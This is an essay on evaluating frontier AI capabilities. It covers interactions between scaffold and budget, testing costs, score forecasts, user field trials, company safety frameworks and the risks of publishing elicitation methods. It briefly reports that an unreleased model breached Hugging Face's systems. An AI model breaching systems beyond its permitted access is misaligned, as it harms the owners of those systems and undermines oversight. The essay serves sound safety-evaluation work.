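Testing every scaffold with every budget soon becomes expensive, but a small plan can reveal a great deal. Suppose that an evaluator has two models, two scaffolds and two token budgets, which make eight combinations, or cells. These are invented success rates:

| Model | Scaffold | 1 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Plain | 5% | 8% |
| Older | With tools | 8% | 12% |
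| Newer | Plain | 10% | 15% |
| Newer | With tools | 15% | 70% |

An evaluator who starts with the older model, the plain scaffold and the small budget, and changes one thing at a time, will test four combinations. From a starting success rate of 5%, the newer model adds 5 points, the tools add 3 and the larger budget adds 3. Adding these gains together gives an estimate of 16% for all three changes, but the actual rate is 70%.

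Testing the changes in pairs would not reveal this either. Each pair scores only 1 or 2 points higher than the separate gains predict, so someone who had seen every cell except the last would expect about 21%. The remaining 49 points come from a three-way interaction, which appears only when all three changes are present. This could happen if the older model can't use the tools, and the newer model can but needs many steps to benefit from them.

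An evaluator can test eight cells with the same number of runs as four. For example, 400 runs allow 50 in each of eight cells or 100 in each of four. To estimate the average effect of the tools, the eight-cell plan compares 200 runs with tools to 200 without, while the four-cell plan compares 100 with 100, so the random error is about 30% smaller with eight cells. In this example, though, the evaluator should report all the cells, because the average effect of 17 points is misleading. Tools add 3 to 5 points in three of the comparisons and 55 in the fourth.

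The evaluator can save money by taking the small-budget results from the long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, so that four sets of runs fill all eight cells. This works only if the agent doesn't pace itself to fit its budget. An agent that knows it has 20 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, whereas one with a limit of 1 million would hurry.

An evaluator who can run only four separate cells would do better to keep the three single changes and replace the weakest combination with the strongest. The results would then be 10%, 8%, 8% and 70%, which would show that the strongest combination scores far higher than any single change, but not which interaction was responsible. An evaluator concerned only with danger should start with the strongest combination and drop the older model first. A low score there would not rule out a dangerous capability, because an elaborate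 scaffold can make a model worse, as Kimi K2.6's own scaffold did on the finance exams. The next test should therefore use the other scaffold with the same large budget.

When evaluators have to limit testing, cutting tasks is often better than cutting cells. With 50 runs in a cell, the standard error is at most about 7 percentage points, which is too large to rank similar models but small enough to detect a 55-point jump.

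The cost also depends heavily on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the cost of running 14 models on 50 software repairs. In its SWE-Agent results, the cheapest run, with DeepSeek R1, cost about $4, and the most expensive, with Claude Opus 4.1, cost about $1,790. Eight runs would cost $33 with DeepSeek R1 and $14,300 with Claude Opus 4.1. A low price may also reflect a failed test. DeepSeek R1 solved nothing, while DeepSeek V3 solved 24% for $12. A score of zero from a capable model is a reason to read the transcripts before reporting the result. Prices have since fallen for strong models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists an average cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, or about $65 for 50 tasks. Harder tasks and longer runs cost much more.

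### Can cheap tests predict expensive ones?

Evaluators could run fewer long agent tests if they could predict the results from data that is easier to collect. A 2025 paper compared six methods of prediction. The simplest predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the score. The general measure was either a summary of results on many benchmarks or an Elo rating, which, as in chess, comes from head-to-head comparisons.

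Any such forecast depends on how much elicitation was used to produce its data. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The forecasters therefore predicted early 2026 scores of about 55% for general agents with low elicitation and about 85% with high elicitation.

The first prediction was much too low. The SWE-bench team says it runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude 4.5 Opus solved 76.8% in that scaffold, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The second prediction was fairly good. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

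The forecasters had expected a gap of about 30 points between low and high elicitation, but these two results differ by about 4. High elicitation multiplied the odds of success by 3.3 for the model in the original data, but by only 1.3 between the later results. The later figures come from different testers, so the comparison is rough. Still, the smaller gap fits the evidence that developers have trained much of the necessary skill into their models, at least for software repair. Forecasts that extrapolate from simple agents' scores can miss this kind of change.

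Asking people for forecasts has worked about as well on some benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, slightly less accurate than the high-elicitation prediction. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted 1.1, and the best result was 1.13, although on only five of the seven tasks. But they predicted 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and the best system scored 82%. Some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. The forecasters also underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half, so predicting some benchmarks well did not mean they could predict the models' economic impact.

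Evaluators can also design short tests for the skills that long tasks need. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested models for qualities such as persistence and adaptability, then used the results to predict the models' scores on SWE-Bench. Some of the short tests were unusually predictive, but these findings are preliminary.

Such tests give early warning only if the warning signs appear before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single improvement could produce both at once. Better elicitation is one such improvement. In the eight-cell example, the newer model looks weak in every test until it has both the tools and the larger budget, and then it reaches 70%. These tests help evaluators decide which models and tasks to examine first, but a low forecast is a poor reason to skip the full test.

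### Tests with real users

The US military separates tests of equipment from tests of how people use it. In *developmental* tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its technical requirements, such as range or resistance to heat. In *operational* tests, troops use it in the field. Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, defines these as field tests under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users.

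The law has long required major weapons to undergo an operational test before full-rate production. An assessment based only on computer models or design documents does not qualify, so a simulation like Biddle's could not replace the field test. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in the jobs they would do if the weapon were used in combat. These rules address the risk that a weapon works for the engineers who built it but fails when soldiers use it.

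Most AI benchmarks resemble developmental tests. The trial by Bean and colleagues was closer to an operational test because members of the public used the chatbots, though they were pretending to be ill. A hospital or company choosing a system needs evidence from operational tests with its own staff working under their usual deadlines.

Tests for misuse need skilled users rather than randomly chosen ones. If only one person in 100 could draw out a dangerous capability, a trial with 50 randomly chosen people would have a 61% chance of including nobody who could. The testers need time to learn the model and build their own scaffolds. Evaluators also need a comparison group with the same skills and ordinary tools but no access to the model. Without that comparison, they can't tell what the model added, as in the case of the spies who used Claude Code.

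Field tests also go out of date faster for models than for tanks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and re-evaluated key models. A user who makes a similar upgrade may get better performance from a model than its evaluators did before release.

### What do the rules require?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation and a timetable for evaluations among the features that company policies share. The details differ, as a comparison with the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI shows. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

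| Framework | Elicitation | Safety margin | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (2025) | State of the art, and at least equal to what relevant attackers could do | Required, but no figure | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Significant effort" to investigate risks, but no set method | No figure | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
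| OpenAI (April 2025) | Treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound | No figure | Frequent cheap tests and occasional thorough ones |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Suitable scaffolding and other additions | Alert threshold below the level of concern | Regular tests of the most powerful models |

The EU code has the most specific guidance on elicitation. It calls for developers to adjust the scaffold, tools and test-time compute, and to match the conditions in which people will use the model. But its "state of the art" standard for elicitation is hard to enforce. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the code uses the same phrase for risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it means there. They also argue for assessing the risks of the whole system, including its tools and scaffold, instead of the model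 alone.

The history of Anthropic's policy shows why numerical safety margins are difficult to set. The first version, from 2023, mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer so that a model that passed would still be safe after some further scaling. Anthropic dropped both figures in 2024. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that specific methods can become outdated and that the science could not yet support confident predictions about the right buffer. Anthropic also says that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The May 2025 version allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

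Dropping the figures was honest, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Developers could help by publishing the scaffolds, budgets and success rates behind each judgement, and by saying whether scores were still rising when the test stopped.

The rules on retesting also have a gap. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and adapt a model, even if the model had not changed. The current policy (version 3.4 as of 2 December 2026) requires regular reports on all publicly available models, but only a new and significantly more capable model triggers an extra analysis between reports. A much better scaffold for an existing model could therefore go unassessed for up to six months.

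As written, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* handles this better because it also covers major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two levels of testing, cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent "Deep Dives". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face's systems.

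Google DeepMind's approach relies most openly on early warning. Its alert threshold is meant to flag models that could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. That works if capabilities grow gradually, but a new tool or scaffold could push a model past both the alert threshold and the dangerous level at once.

None of the three companies' policies requires as much independence as the US military's rule. Anthropic, for instance, must obtain a full external review only when its oversight trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information.

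### Does better elicitation spread the capability?

When an evaluator finds a better way to use a model, an attacker could copy it. The risk is greatest where a simple change brings a large gain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that fairly straightforward improvements to scaffolds will make models significantly more useful on very large tasks. If the same is true of hacking, publishing an improved scaffold would help attackers.

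Fine-tuning creates a more serious problem, because a model trained to reveal a dangerous ability is worth stealing. Barnett and Thiergart therefore consider strong security essential for any safety argument that depends on evaluators having better access than attackers.

If evaluators kept every method secret, other researchers could not check their results, and defenders would not learn what to prepare for. Secrecy also achieves little when the method is already common, as the spies' open-source tools were.

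For tests of ordinary programming, evaluators can usually publish the whole scaffold. For tests of weapons or serious hacking, they can publish the success rate, the budget and the skill of the testers, and show the scaffold only to outside reviewers. This would let outsiders judge how hard the evaluators had searched without giving attackers the method. Anthropic's rules for external review already allow something similar, since reviewers see almost the whole report and may publish their criticisms but not the confidential details.
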